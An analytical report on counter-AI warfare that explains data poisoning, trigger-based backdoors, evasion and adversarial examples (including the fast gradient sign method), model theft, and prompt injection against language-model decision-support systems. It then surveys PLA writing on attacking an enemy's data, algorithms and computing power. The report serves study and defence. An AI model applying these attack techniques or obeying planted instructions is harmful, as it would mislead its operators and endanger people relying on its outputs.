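# Counter-AI warfare in American, Chinese and Russian military thinking

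## How military AI systems learn, and how they can be attacked

Counter-AI warfare is military action meant to make an enemy's artificial intelligence (AI) system fail, mislead its users or become unusable. An attacker may deceive the system's sensors, corrupt the data it learns from, exploit weaknesses in its model, or destroy the computers that run it. US forces have already used software in Iraq and Syria that picks out people and objects in images, as Elie Alhajjar of the US Army Cyber Institute notes in AFCEA's *Adversarial Machine Learning Poses a New Threat to National Security*. Officers and scholars in the United States, China and Russia now write about how to defeat such software, but much of what they publish is opinion without official standing.

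Most of these systems use machine learning. To train a model to recognise a tank, engineers collect many examples and run a program that adjusts the model's internal numbers, its weights, until its answers match the ones people gave. The model's behaviour therefore depends on its data rather than on rules written by engineers, who cannot simply read the weights to find out what rules the model follows. Adversarial machine learning studies attacks that exploit this dependence on data. The field's standard vocabulary comes from *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a civilian taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology whose definitions apply to military systems with little change.

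### From the first image to the commander

*Artificial Intelligence, Real Risks* (Starck, Bierbrauer and Maxwell, 2022) traces the development, use and maintenance of a hypothetical model that recognises enemy armoured vehicles. Suppose the model runs on drone video and passes each vehicle it recognises to a commander as a possible target. Its developers first collect daylight and infrared images of the vehicles, in good and bad light and from many angles. People then label each image as a tank, a truck or something else. There are too many images for analysts to check that every label is correct, or that the collection covers every type of vehicle the drone will meet.

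Data poisoning means corrupting the data from which a model learns. An enemy might break into the database of training pictures, but it can more easily alter its own vehicles before they are photographed. Starck and colleagues imagine an army that paints a red star on every vehicle it expects a drone to photograph. All the labels are correct, yet the model comes to associate armoured vehicles with red stars. When war begins, the army removes the stars, and it can paint them on civilian vehicles to draw fire. This is a thought experiment, and the deception would be difficult to carry out. If the developers also have pictures of the vehicles without stars, the model can learn to rely on other features.

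Someone with access to the labels can poison the data more directly by changing "tank" to "truck" on selected images. Poisoning that lowers overall accuracy tends to show up in ordinary performance measures, according to Vassilev and colleagues. Targeted poisoning is much harder to detect because it changes the model's output on only a few inputs.

A backdoor is hidden behaviour, planted in a model, that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Researchers demonstrated the method in 2017 by adding a small patch to some training images and changing their labels. The trained model then gave the attacker's chosen answer for any image with the patch. Later experiments used sunglasses and earrings as triggers against face recognition, and a model that identifies vehicles could in principle respond the same way to a pattern of tape on a turret. The attacker usually has to plant the behaviour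 and later display the trigger. Developers often start from a model that another organisation trained, use outside software libraries or rent a cloud provider's computers, and a hostile supplier of any of these could tamper with the weights or the code. Some backdoors survive further training on clean data. Testing before fielding gives limited reassurance because the model behaves normally on images without the trigger.

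Once the drone is flying, the enemy controls the scene in front of its camera. In an evasion attack, the enemy changes the input to a trained model so that it gives a wrong answer. For example, Starck and colleagues write that if the training images showed tanks in desert camouflage, the enemy could repaint its tanks for woodland. The repainted tanks would be out of distribution, meaning unlike anything in the model's training data. Repainting takes no mathematics, whereas an adversarial example is a more exact tool, an input that an attacker has altered by calculation so that the model misreads it. (Vassilev and colleagues use the term more loosely, for any modified input that induces a mistake.) Alhajjar argues in an AFCEA article that both should be expected in war. Armies most want to send machines where soldiers would be in greatest danger, and in those places the other side has the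 most control over the surroundings and the time to prepare them.

The enemy can also attack the computers and links around the model. It might destroy the processor, cut the video feed, or break into the network and alter the list of targets. Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on the platform to ordinary cybersecurity. Energy-latency attacks are near the boundary between attacks on the platform and attacks on the model. In these, the enemy feeds the model inputs that require far more computation than usual, which slows the system and heats the hardware. That would matter on a small drone with a limited battery.

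An enemy can steal a model by obtaining the model itself or a working imitation of it. Capturing a drone may be enough. Starck and colleagues also describe theft from a distance, in which an enemy sends out vehicles of different types and notes which ones provoke a response. Vassilev and colleagues summarise research which found that such queries cannot produce an exact copy, though an attacker can sometimes build an imitation that performs about as well. The attacker usually wants the copy to test which disguises or alterations succeed before trying them on the real system. A related technique, the inference attack, tests whether a particular image was in the training data. If the developers had used secret photographs of a new weapon, its owner could learn that they had obtained them.

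Retraining exposes a model to poisoning again. As vehicles and tactics change, developers update the model with recent video, and the enemy has influenced what that video shows. The real-world poisoning cases that Vassilev and colleagues describe are all civilian, and in each the attackers relied on such updating. Twitter users corrupted Microsoft's Tay chatbot within 24 hours of its release in 2016. Spammers sent millions of emails to try to distort Gmail's filter, and someone submitted doctored samples of ransomware to VirusTotal, a service that classifies malicious software.

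### Why many small changes can flip an answer

The model's failure on the repainted tank is easy to understand, because its training data included no tanks painted that way. Adversarial examples are harder to explain, because the altered picture may look unchanged to a person. A linear classifier, a very simple kind of model, shows how this can happen. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and bases its answer on the total.

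The blog post *Breaking Linear Classifiers on ImageNet* works through an example with ten inputs. Suppose these are ten measurements from a picture of a tank, and that a total below zero means "tank" and a total above zero means "truck".

| Input | Weight | Contribution | Altered input | New contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 | −2 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| −1 | −1 | 1 | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
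| −2 | −1 | 2 | −2.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | −1 | −2 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| −4 | 1 | −4 | −3.5 | −3.5 |
| 5 | −1 | −5 | 4.5 | −4.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| **Total** | | **−3** | | **2** |

The formula $1/(1+e^{-s})$ converts a total $s$ into a probability. A total of −3 gives "truck" a probability of about 5%, so the classifier outputs "tank" with 95% confidence. The attacker then raises each input by 0.5 where its weight is positive and lowers it by 0.5 where the weight is negative. The ten changes each add 0.5 to the total, which raises it from −3 to 2 and the probability of "truck" to 88%.

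A shift of 0.5 is not small for inputs that mostly lie between 1 and 5, but images have far more than ten inputs. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the general rule that if an attacker moves each of $n$ inputs by an amount $\epsilon$, and the weights have average size $m$, the total moves by $\epsilon m n$. A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels has 12,288 inputs. With weights of the same size as in the table, changing each input by about 0.0004 would move the total by the same five points. Real image models tend to have smaller weights, so the attacker needs larger changes, but small changes still add up across many inputs.

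To fool a model, changes to its input have to line up with its weights. Random disturbance pushes the weighted total up in some places and down in others, and most of it cancels out, so a model may cope well with dust or a poor picture and still fail against a calculated alteration. Goodfellow and colleagues tested a simple linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. When they moved every pixel by a quarter of the range from black to white, in the direction set by the weights, it got 99% wrong, though people could still read digits altered that much.

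Modern image models are deep networks, with many layers of calculation, and no single fixed weight ties a pixel to the answer. The attacker can still find the harmful direction by turning the training procedure around. Training holds the image fixed and asks how the answer would change if each weight moved slightly. The attacker holds the weights fixed and asks the same about each pixel. Goodfellow and colleagues built their "fast gradient sign method" on this, with the alteration

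$$\eta = \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)).$$

$J$ is the model's error on image $x$ with correct label $y$ and weights $\theta$, and the gradient $\nabla_x J$ shows how that error changes with each pixel. The method shifts every pixel by the same small step $\epsilon$ in whichever direction increases the error. A step equal to the smallest difference an 8-bit image can record was enough to change the answer of GoogLeNet, a leading image classifier at the time.

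Near-linear behaviour may not be what makes deep networks vulnerable to these attacks. Tests reported in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) contradicted the assumption behind the linear account. Networks behaved in markedly non-linear ways even close to an ordinary image, and more so in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) lists several rival explanations, including that models rely on features that help to separate the categories but are easily disturbed. The table shows how small changes can add up, but it does not fully explain why a particular network fails, and attacks can work without a full explanation.

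Military attackers are limited by their access to the target model and by physical conditions. Calculating an attack is easiest with the model's weights, which is why model theft matters. Without them, an attacker can build a substitute model and hope that what fools it also fools the target, an effect called transferability. An attacker can also query the target itself, often fewer than 1,000 times with recent methods, but this is much harder to arrange against a drone overhead than against an online service. Unless attackers have broken into the video link, they cannot edit pixels and must use paint, panels and objects that stay effective as distance, angle and light change. Researchers have done this with stickers on road signs and printed spectacle frames, but it is far less certain how well such attacks work in the field.

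### Systems that read

The vehicle model takes in only pictures. A decision-support system, software that gathers data and recommends targets or actions to a commander, may combine that model's output with radar tracks, patrol reports, intercepted messages and news. Developers increasingly build such software around large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and produce text in reply. Many of these models also look up documents while answering, so an enemy who can get a document into the collection can attack the system without tampering with its training data or breaking into its computers.

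Prompt injection works because a language model receives its operator's instructions and outside material as one stream of text, so a sentence in a retrieved report can act as a command. In demonstrations collected by Vassilev and colleagues, planted text made models summarise sources wrongly, conceal particular sources, stop using their search tools or waste time on pointless tasks. One research team showed that a single poisoned document in a knowledge base could steer a model's answers. If the software can also send messages or run programs, planted text can redirect those actions too.

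None of those demonstrations took place in war, but intelligence systems are clearly exposed to such attacks because they exist to read what the enemy writes and transmits. Errors can also compound. If the drone's model mislabels a decoy as a tank, the decision-support system may treat the report as independent evidence, and the commander may read a confident paragraph without looking at the picture.

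### Doctrine, opinion and outside analysis

The possibility of an attack is weak evidence that any armed force intends to use it. The evidence for intentions is mostly written and comes in three grades.

Doctrine is officially approved guidance on how a force fights. If a doctrinal publication tells units to attack the enemy's AI, the military has endorsed the idea and presumably expects commanders to plan and train for it. But the units may lack the means to do so, and forces at war often depart from their manuals. A lack of such instructions in published doctrine proves even less, because armies keep some of their doctrine secret.

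Articles in military newspapers and journals show which ideas officers and scholars think worth arguing for. Two serving captains and the deputy director of the Army Cyber Institute wrote *Artificial Intelligence, Real Risks*, but West Point's Modern War Institute published it with a notice that its articles are "unofficial expressions of opinion". *AI Hacking* (Kurtz, 2025) appeared on a US military website, but it is one engineer's general overview and does not commit the military to any policy. Chinese and Russian articles should be read with the same caution, even when they appear in newspapers that the armed forces run. A state that controls its press presumably tolerates the ideas published there, but it may not have adopted them. The evidence that it has is stronger when senior authors repeat an idea over several years, or when purchases and exercises match it.

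Outside analysis from think tanks, foreign scholars and intelligence agencies can collect and translate material that few readers would otherwise find. But the analyst picks the quotations, and a dozen lines from unconnected authors can look like a single programme. As evidence of what a military will do, such work is no more reliable than its source documents, unless the analyst adds independent evidence such as budgets, contracts or observed exercises.

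## What separates counter-AI from jamming, hacking and ordinary deception

Jamming reaches an enemy's equipment by radio energy, and hacking reaches it through computers. Counter-AI is defined by its target, so a single act can be both jamming and counter-AI. An act counts as counter-AI if it deliberately targets an AI system and works through the way the system processes information or through something the system needs to run.

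The means of attack does not separate counter-AI from the older categories, because those categories already overlap. In a study for the US Army, *Distinguishing Electromagnetic Attack from Offensive Cyberspace Actions*, Olson, Catudal and colleagues (2024) concluded that no clean line between jamming and hacking was feasible. They describe two hypothetical attacks on the sensors of an air defence system. In one, the attacker blinds the sensors with radio energy, and in the other, a crafted signal makes them report false data. Either way, the system fails to identify hostile aircraft. Both attacks would also be counter-AI if the system used a trained model to identify aircraft and the attacker wanted to defeat that model, but neither would be if the system followed rules that engineers had written by hand.

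### What the definition leaves out

Many countermeasures work against machines that contain no AI. The legal article *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?* (Kwik, 2024) gives the example of smoke, which defeats a laser-guided bomb by blocking its line of sight, without any trained model having to fail.

An attack is counter-AI only if the attacker chooses the target or the method because of the target's AI. Soldiers who shoot down a drone destroy any model on board, but they would have fired at it even if it carried none. *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, an Atlantic Council report by Kunertova (2026), defines AI countermeasures more broadly, listing everything from nets and guns to nuclear weapons designed to disable electronics with an electromagnetic pulse. As more drones carry recognition software, nearly all air defence would become counter-AI under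 that broader definition, and the term would no longer be much use.

The act must also be deliberate. If an army paints its tanks white for winter to hide them from soldiers with binoculars, an enemy model trained on green tanks may miss them, but nobody has attacked the model. The model's owner may be unable to tell this from an attack. Complex AI systems also fail by themselves, as Kunertova points out, which makes foreign interference hard to distinguish from malfunction. Outsiders who try to count counter-AI incidents have the same difficulty.

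The last condition excludes attempts to influence people without affecting the AI system. C4ISRNET's *US must develop measures to counter Chinese artificial intelligence* (2025), an opinion article, proposes exploiting the biases of enemy leaders to degrade their AI. That would count as counter-AI if the bias ended up in the system, for example because officers left unwelcome images out of its training data. Flattering a general until he ignores a sound recommendation is ordinary deception, because the system still works.

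### Six hard cases

Kwik analyzes only altered inputs and poisoned training data because these methods work only against AI, while a virus works against any software. He does not deny that armies can also use viruses against AI, but his limit is a convenient narrow definition. The table compares it with the working definition and a wide one that covers any action against equipment that uses AI.

| Case | Working definition | Narrow definition | Wide definition |
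|---|---|---|---|
| Inflatable tank that fools people and machines | Yes, if planners aim it at a model | No | Yes |
| Pattern that fools only a machine | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Jammed drone link | Only if the aim is to cut off a model | No | Yes, if the drone uses AI |
| Bombed data centre | Yes, if the attacker chose it for its AI | No | Yes |
| False web pages that a language model later reads | Yes, if the author wrote them for an enemy's model | Yes, on the same condition | Yes |
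| True reports sent to overload an analyst's software | Yes, if the software is the target | No | Yes |

Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* (2025) mentions a Chinese company that advertises full-size inflatable radar vehicles with moving parts. It also describes an exercise at Zhurihe, in the Gobi Desert, where the Red commander scattered decoy guns and imitated the signatures of real units. The opposing Blue force, which was using AI-assisted targeting, fired at the decoys, gave away its own positions and lost more than half its fire units. The article does not separate the software's mistakes from those of the people watching the sensors, so the exercise is decent evidence that decoys work against a force that uses AI but much weaker evidence that they fool the AI itself.

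A decoy of this kind counts as counter-AI if planners put it out to mislead a model, but if they were thinking only of human observers, it is ordinary deception that also happens to affect a model. The decoy looks the same in both cases, so a photograph of an inflatable tank is weak evidence that an army practises counter-AI. Orders, training material or a design fitted to a particular recognition system would be stronger evidence.

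An inflatable tank can fool both people and machines, but some patterns fool only machines. Kwik recounts that in 2017, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology printed a plastic turtle that Google's image classifier labelled a rifle from many angles, with about 90% certainty. Kwik's *Anti-AI Countermeasures in Warfare* shows a T-shirt that prevents a detection program from detecting its wearer while the whole pattern is in view. Unlike a hacker, who might take control of the machine, an attacker using such a pattern makes it give a wrong answer without touching it.

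Jamming the link of a drone that only sends video to its pilot has nothing to do with AI. It counts as counter-AI if the video feeds a model on a server in the rear and the jammers want to deprive that model of data. If the model runs on the drone, cutting the link may do it no harm. Kunertova writes that jamming is an option against autonomous drones only when they coordinate by communicating with one another. Jamming can also lead an enemy to adopt AI, because machine vision lets drones find their position without satellite navigation by comparing the ground with stored satellite images.

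A bomb can destroy a data centre whatever software it runs, so whether the strike counts as counter-AI depends on why the attacker chose the building. Attackers can also target the electricity supply, the cooling water or the undersea cables, all of which Kunertova lists. At some point the targets become too indirect for the label to be useful. A power station that feeds both a data centre and a city is a target for many reasons, and calling a strike on it counter-AI would require some evidence that the planners mainly wanted to stop the AI.

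A government that publishes false stories for human readers is not attacking a model, even if a developer's software later collects the pages as training data. But an attacker can also leave tampered data online on purpose, Kwik notes, for careless developers to pick up. False pages might also target a decision-support system that searches the web while it answers. Pages written to influence a public chatbot's answers use the same technique, but they are closer to propaganda than to military action.

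An army could overload the enemy's software with true reports, transmitting so much genuine but trivial radio traffic that the software falls behind or buries the message that matters. Kunertova warns about floods of inputs that are inaccurate or that fit no pattern the software knows, and accurate ones could do similar harm. This is counter-AI without deception, since nobody has to believe anything false. If the software keeps up but passes on more than the analyst can read, it is an older kind of attack, aimed at a person's attention rather than at the software.

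### The machine, its user and the user's trust

An autonomous weapon can waste a missile on a painted wall without any person forming a false belief. US deception doctrine does not fit this case well. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-13.4* treats the target of military deception as a decision maker, who receives information through a conduit. The Federation of American Scientists' *Competing Observables* (2017) quotes the official term for the false sign, an "observable", which is an indicator in the enemy's conduit that should make the target act or hold back. In those terms, a drone's camera, its model and the operator's display are all conduit, and the commander is the target. When a weapon strikes without a person's approval, there is no deceived decision maker at the end of the conduit, so the definition can apply only if the trick also misleads the commander who sent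 the weapon.

When a person must approve the strike, an attacker can deceive that person through the machine. Kwik imagines an altered input that distorts what a remote operator sees, so that the operator approves an attack on his own side's compound. US doctrine calls any sign that contradicts a deception or casts doubt on it a "competing observable". A pattern that fools only a machine creates one whenever someone opens the image, because a person can see the tank. An inflatable tank can fool people too, at least until they look closely. Machine-only patterns should therefore work best against weapons that act alone and against users who see only a label or a dot on a map. Where people look at the imagery, the older kind of decoy is probably the better choice.

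Attackers may also want the user to stop trusting the machine. In one method, which Kwik calls "random drop", the attacker tries to make the system commit many mistakes of any kind, which is technically easier than causing a particular one. The owner may then withdraw the system, perhaps along with every other copy. A single incident could also be enough. Kwik suggests that if a tampered bag made an automatic turret fire on villagers, public anger could force an army to retire a whole fleet that otherwise worked well.

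It would be hard to destroy trust in a system while also using it to deceive its user. A commander has to trust a system before it can mislead him, so deception requires its errors to stay hidden, whereas destroying trust requires people to notice them. False rumours that a system is unreliable might also get it switched off, but they do not affect the system itself, so they count as propaganda and not as counter-AI.

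### Other things called counter-AI

Some writers use "counter-AI" to mean protecting their own side's systems. A former leader of digital transformation at the CIA does so in The Cipher Brief, where the "offensive capabilities" are red teams that attack their own organisation's models to find weaknesses. *The Case for Hybrid Counter-AI*, in the Australian defence publication The Forge, uses the term even more loosely, to mean beating an enemy who fights with AI.

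Using AI to deceive people differs from counter-AI warfare because it targets people rather than AI systems. Kunertova expects adversaries to use AI to generate tailored propaganda and impersonate allied leaders. Such deception overlaps with counter-AI warfare only when someone uses AI to produce fakes for an enemy's model.

"Adversarial AI" is a related but narrower term than counter-AI. *Understanding Adversarial AI* (Arif, 2025) uses it for attacks on models and their data by poisoning, evasion or extraction. Extraction means stealing information through repeated queries. On its own it is espionage rather than counter-AI, because the enemy's system keeps working, but it may help prepare a counter-AI attack.

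Official definitions may eventually settle some of this. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms*, published alongside glossaries by Chinese experts, offers wording to use until official policy replaces it.

### Whether the idea is new

Kunertova argues that military AI brings no vulnerabilities "fundamentally new in kind" compared with existing cyber risks. AI systems depend on data, algorithms and computing power, and armed forces already have the means to attack each of these, such as hacking, electronic warfare and explosives. The experts she consulted thought the most likely attacks were blinding reconnaissance sensors, spreading misinformation to confuse the algorithms, damaging undersea cables and spying on suppliers' laboratories. They judged computing power to be the least vulnerable component and people the most, because of phishing, manipulation, bias and loss of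 skill.

In her account, commanders' dependence on AI to see and decide changes how much damage an old attack does. In the future she considers most plausible, good cyber hygiene and resilient power supplies keep the danger manageable.

Her evidence is expert judgement from interviews and a closed workshop held in partnership with NATO's chief scientist, not tests on models. It is a reasonable guide to what an enemy would try first, but a poorer guide to whether the less likely attacks work in an unfamiliar way.

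Kwik agrees that the purpose is old, and he compares a drone tricked into wasting its ammunition with the false reports that led German bombers astray in the Second World War. But he thinks the attacker exploits a different kind of weakness. A human observer is more likely to mistake a tractor for a tank in a blizzard, and a commander can allow for that. A model might cope with heavy snow but fail because of a bumper sticker, which even careful planners would have had no reason to expect.

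He also worries that, because systems in a fleet probably share one underlying model, a hidden backdoor could let an enemy briefly direct all of them. The US Department of Defense has likened this to monoculture, the planting of a single crop that one disease can wipe out. Two tank crews, by contrast, may not fall for the same trick. But ordinary software has always had this problem, since a bug affects every computer that runs the program. Copying therefore sets AI apart from soldiers but not from computers, which is the comparison Kunertova makes.

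The Cipher Brief article gives a different reason for calling these attacks new: they need not change any code and so escape ordinary security monitoring. This argument seems weaker than it sounds. Olson and colleagues observe that a computer does not distinguish sharply between data and code, and that every electronic attack on a computer works by influencing what it executes. Crafted signals could break receivers from outside long before receivers used neural networks.

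The stronger argument is that a trained model's weaknesses are harder to repair. When engineers find the programming error that a crafted signal exploits, they can usually correct it and check the correction. No single line of code causes a trained model's mistake about the bumper sticker. Engineers can retrain the model on pictures of stickers, but they cannot be confident that this removes the weakness rather than one example of it. The Cipher Brief reports that researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology warned in 2024 that available defences offered no robust assurance of fully mitigating the risks.

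So Kunertova is right about the routes and purposes of attack, and most of what the working definition covers, including decoys, jamming and bombing, is old. But her claim goes too far for evasion and poisoning, which involve a kind of fault that cyber hygiene does not address. Her recommendations allow for this better than her claim does, since they include data-poisoning drills with industry and exercises in which troops practise questioning AI outputs while an adversary manipulates the inputs.

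## Chinese writing on attacking data, algorithms and computing power

On 20 May 2025 *PLA Daily*, the newspaper of the People's Liberation Army (PLA, China's armed forces), published "Focusing on Counter-AI Operations in Intelligentized Warfare", an essay by Kang Ruizhi and Li Shengjie. Morris, Gao and Wei (2025) cite the Chinese original, 关注智能化战争中的反人工智能作战, as part of a series on data in war in *PLA Watch #5*, a newsletter from the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis. Defense One describes what is probably the same essay at some length, since the newspaper, month and subject match. The essay divides an enemy's AI into data, algorithms and computing power, and proposes ways to attack each. Kang and Li wrote for readers who already knew several PLA ideas about how war is changing.

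### Intelligentized warfare

Chinese theorists divide military history into forms of war by the main weapons of each period. A writer in PLA Daily (2019) counts four so far: war with blades and bows, war with firearms, mechanized war and informatized war. In this scheme, a new form begins only when equipment, the organisation of forces and the way they fight have all changed fundamentally, with equipment leading the change. In *人民解放軍から見た人工知能の軍事に対するインパクト*, a Japanese study of how the PLA sees AI, Iida (飯田, 2020) uses a 2013 strategy textbook by the PLA's Academy of Military Science to describe the shift from mechanized to informatized war. Mechanized armies won by using matter and energy to destroy people and equipment. Informatized armies also rely on information, which sensors and networks carry to the weapons.

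Intelligentized warfare, in which AI is central, would come next. The 2019 writer did not yet count it as a fifth form, and saw only intelligent features growing stronger as informatized war matured. Iida found PLA writers arguing that the change could be revolutionary, depending on how far AI develops. They expected that commanders would share decisions with machines and that unmanned weapons would do most of the fighting, while people moved back from the front to set strategy and direct campaigns. In October 2024 a group of Chinese theorists described a coming style of war "driven by algorithms", with drone swarms as the main way of fighting, according to *China trains AI-controlled weapons with learning from hawks, coyotes*, a Wall Street Journal report carried in Hindustan Times.

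Official documents contain much less. Toyo Keizai's *中国軍が猛進する｢智能化戦争｣と新たに掲げる第3の作戦｢控制戦｣の実態*, a Japanese magazine article from October 2026, traces the term "intelligentized war" through them. In its 2019 defence white paper, the Chinese government wrote that intelligentized war was beginning to appear, reportedly the first official use of the term. In 2020 the Communist Party's Central Committee called for the combined development of mechanization, informatization and intelligentization, which is still the policy for building up the armed forces. No law or white paper defines intelligentized war, so the article uses a definition by Senior Colonel Li Minghai, a professor at the PLA's National Defence University. He describes a single integrated war across land, sea, air, space, the electromagnetic spectrum, computer networks and human cognition, in which forces use intelligent weapons and matching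 tactics.

Chai and Hsieh (2024), in *中國軍事智能化的發展與挑戰*, a paper from Taiwan's Institute for National Defense and Security Research, expected that the PLA might change its strategic guideline from winning informatized wars to winning intelligentized ones, which implies that it had not done so by the end of 2024. Intelligentized warfare therefore has much more official standing as a direction for modernising the armed forces than as guidance on how to fight.

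### Control of intelligence

PLA authors call the advantage they want *zhizhiquan* (制智权), "control of intelligence", a term formed like the Chinese words for control of the air and sea. A writer in PLA Daily in February 2020 treats it as the key to winning. The writer argues that informatized war kept a human in the loop and relied mainly on human intelligence and the capacity of information systems, whereas intelligentized war puts data in the loop, so the two sides compete first for control of data.

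The rest of that article sets out what China should build. Satellites, drones and undersea sensors would supply the data, and cloud computing would turn it into judgements about targets. Better algorithms would speed up the cycle in which a force observes, orients itself, decides and acts.

Control of the air means being able to fly while the enemy cannot. If control of intelligence works the same way, a force can gain it by improving its own AI or by degrading the enemy's. The three targets in the 2025 essay are the same three things the 2020 writer wanted China to acquire, so the later list looks like the earlier one applied to the enemy. This three-part division is not specifically Chinese, since Kunertova uses it to sort attacks on NATO's systems.

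Disrupting an enemy's AI should appeal most to the side with weaker AI. Chai and Hsieh judge that China cannot soon overtake the United States in military AI, partly because of American technology restrictions. They think the PLA could compensate by concentrating on particular fields or by combining existing equipment in new tactics. Counter-AI suits this approach well because decoys and jammers are much easier to make than the most advanced chips.

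Some earlier articles in *PLA Daily* described AI's weaknesses mainly as a danger to its users. In May 2020 a contributor to PLA Daily (2020) warned that breaking into an enemy's systems is normal in war, and that algorithms built on large amounts of data are still vulnerable to data poisoning. The writer also expected AI systems on the same battlefield to interfere with one another and cause more accidents.

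An April 2021 article in PLA Daily comes closer to a theory of attack. It uses the example of the Allied deception before the Normandy landings in 1944. The Allies sent two reconnaissance aircraft to the Calais area for every one they sent to Normandy, and kept the same ratio for targets attacked and tons of bombs dropped. The flights were real, but a German analyst who simply counted them would have found two-thirds of the evidence pointing to Calais. The article predicts that machines will learn from data, choose targets and strike without people, and that data deception will spread from "between people" to "between machines". The example suits machine learning better than the article says, since a model that learns from proportions will learn whatever proportions the enemy arranges. But the article's advice is defensive, and calls for officers to collect data from several sources and check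 it repeatedly.

### War between systems

The choice of targets also follows from an older PLA idea, systems confrontation (体系对抗). In this view, modern war is a contest between whole networks of sensors, communications, command posts and weapons, and a missile battery is nearly useless without the target's location. A force can therefore win by breaking the points on which the enemy's network depends, without destroying most of the enemy's weapons.

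The idea also appears in PLA writing that has little to do with AI. A July 2021 PLA Daily article on drones lists "system nodes", along with troops and other vital targets, for unmanned forces to attack, and describes how Azerbaijan's drones attacked Armenia's air defences and ground forces in Nagorno-Karabakh. Morris and colleagues summarise two further articles from the May 2025 series. One author argues that a force must know how the enemy's reconnaissance and communications fit together before it can defeat the enemy's kill chains, the sequences of steps from finding a target to hitting it. The other recommends quantifying the enemy's weak points and modelling its likely actions.

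Software that identifies or recommends targets is in the middle of such a chain. Many sensors feed it and many weapons depend on its output, so a planner who thinks in terms of systems will want to attack it. The same reasoning applies to a radio relay or a headquarters. Systems confrontation explains why PLA writers would care about an enemy's AI, but it doesn't explain why they would use corrupted samples or crafted inputs where a missile would do.

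### The fear for China's nuclear missiles

Chinese researchers fear that AI will help American forces detect, track and strike China's nuclear missiles faster. In November 2026 the New York Times published a review of more than 100 recent Chinese studies, which Stanciuc (2026) summarises for The Next Web in *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles*. China's nuclear deterrent works only if enough missiles survive a first strike to hit back. The Federation of American Scientists puts the arsenal at about 620 warheads, while the United States and Russia each have around 1,800 deployed and thousands more in storage. Gerald Brown, a former State Department analyst, told the New York Times that the worry is an attack as soon as any weapon leaves its hiding place or starts to move, according to *中國620枚核彈頭恐難保？*, an account of the investigation in Taiwan's United Daily News.

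Two researchers at the Academy of Military Science wrote that AI and other technologies could shorten the American nuclear decision process, which takes 15 to 30 minutes, to 90 seconds or less. United Daily News describes this as a hypothetical scenario, and the reporting does not show that such a system exists. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : l'armée chinoise craint que l'IA des États-Unis ne détruise ses missiles* (2026) adds that the investigation does not show that AI can already locate Chinese missiles, especially mobile or hidden ones, and contains no official statement from Beijing.

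The worry predates these studies. The PLA Daily contributor who warned about poisoned data in 2020 also imagined a war in which AI locks on to everything from missile silos to aircraft carriers as soon as fighting starts, leaving the other side so little time that both are tempted to strike first.

Linking this fear to counter-AI takes some inference. A country that expects software to search satellite images for its launchers has an obvious interest in creating false launchers and signatures, and in making the software unreliable. But false data could also do harm. The New York Times found Chinese military researchers warning that AI could amplify false information and cause a catastrophic misjudgement about nuclear use. A decoy that hides a launcher helps China keep its deterrent, but a false signal that an American system classifies as a launch could start the war that the deterrent is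 meant to prevent.

The prospect of a conventional war over Taiwan is another motive, and possibly a stronger one. Defense Priorities' *How China's military might use anti-AI tactics on the battlefields* (2025) quotes Lyle Goldstein, an American specialist on China, who named two "wake-up calls" for the PLA: the war in Ukraine and the American "hellscape" plan to fill the waters around Taiwan with drones. The tactics in the May 2025 essay, such as disguising vehicles and flooding the spectrum with noise, are better suited to that kind of fighting than to protecting missile silos.

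### The three parts of the 2025 essay

In Defense One's account, counter-data operations begin with the enemy's sensors. A force uses coatings and emitters to make its vehicles' radar, heat and visual signals match those of a different vehicle. It can even imitate the other vehicle's engine vibration, which some sensors detect. This detail matters because a modern surveillance system may compare several sensors. If a truck returns a tank's radar echo but gives off a truck's heat, the mismatch may give it away. The essay's method is therefore much more demanding than deploying an inflatable tank, and an army would probably have to reserve it for a few important vehicles.

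The other counter-data methods are injecting junk data and slipping corrupted examples into the data the enemy collects. The second is a form of data poisoning. It gives the attacker less feedback than a false signature does, because he may never learn whether the enemy's developers used the corrupted examples.

Counter-algorithm operations exploit the way the model reaches its answers. The essay proposes logic tricks and crafted inputs that break an AI's "reward" signals and lead it into fruitless searches. In reinforcement learning, a program tries many actions and receives a number, the reward, that measures how well each one worked. Suppose an enemy trained its reconnaissance drones in a simulator that gave them points for each new vehicle they found. Decoys that appear briefly and then vanish might keep the drones circling over an empty field, because a quick glimpse of something new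 earned points in training.

This would be hard to do, because developers usually fix a model's weights before fielding it, and it then receives no more rewards. An attacker who cannot alter the rewards has to guess what behaviour they produced, or find a system that continues to learn in combat. Other PLA commentators, summarised by Defense One, want planners to test how enemy algorithms make decisions, which could help with that guess. They also recommend scrambling the signals that guide drone swarms and manoeuvring in unexpected ways, so that the enemy's system meets behaviour unlike its training data. Any competent unit can attempt such manoeuvres without access to the model.

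Counter-computing operations combine hard kill, which normally means physical destruction, with soft kill, which disables equipment by electronic, cyber or deceptive means. The essay lists attacks on data centres and communication links as hard kill, and Defense One's summary also includes cyber strikes in that category. For soft kill, the essay describes saturation, in which the attacker fills the battlefield with electromagnetic noise so that the enemy's computers use up their limited capacity on worthless signals and the commander's decisions slow down.

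Whether saturation works depends on which part of the software needs the most computation. A typical image model does about as much calculation on an empty field as on a crowded one, so extra objects hardly slow it. Tracking software is more vulnerable because it has to match new detections to the objects it is already tracking. The simplest method compares every detection with every tracked object, so 20 of each require 400 comparisons and 2,000 of each require four million. Engineers reduce the load by comparing only detections and objects that are close together, so attackers would do best to crowd many false targets into a small area.

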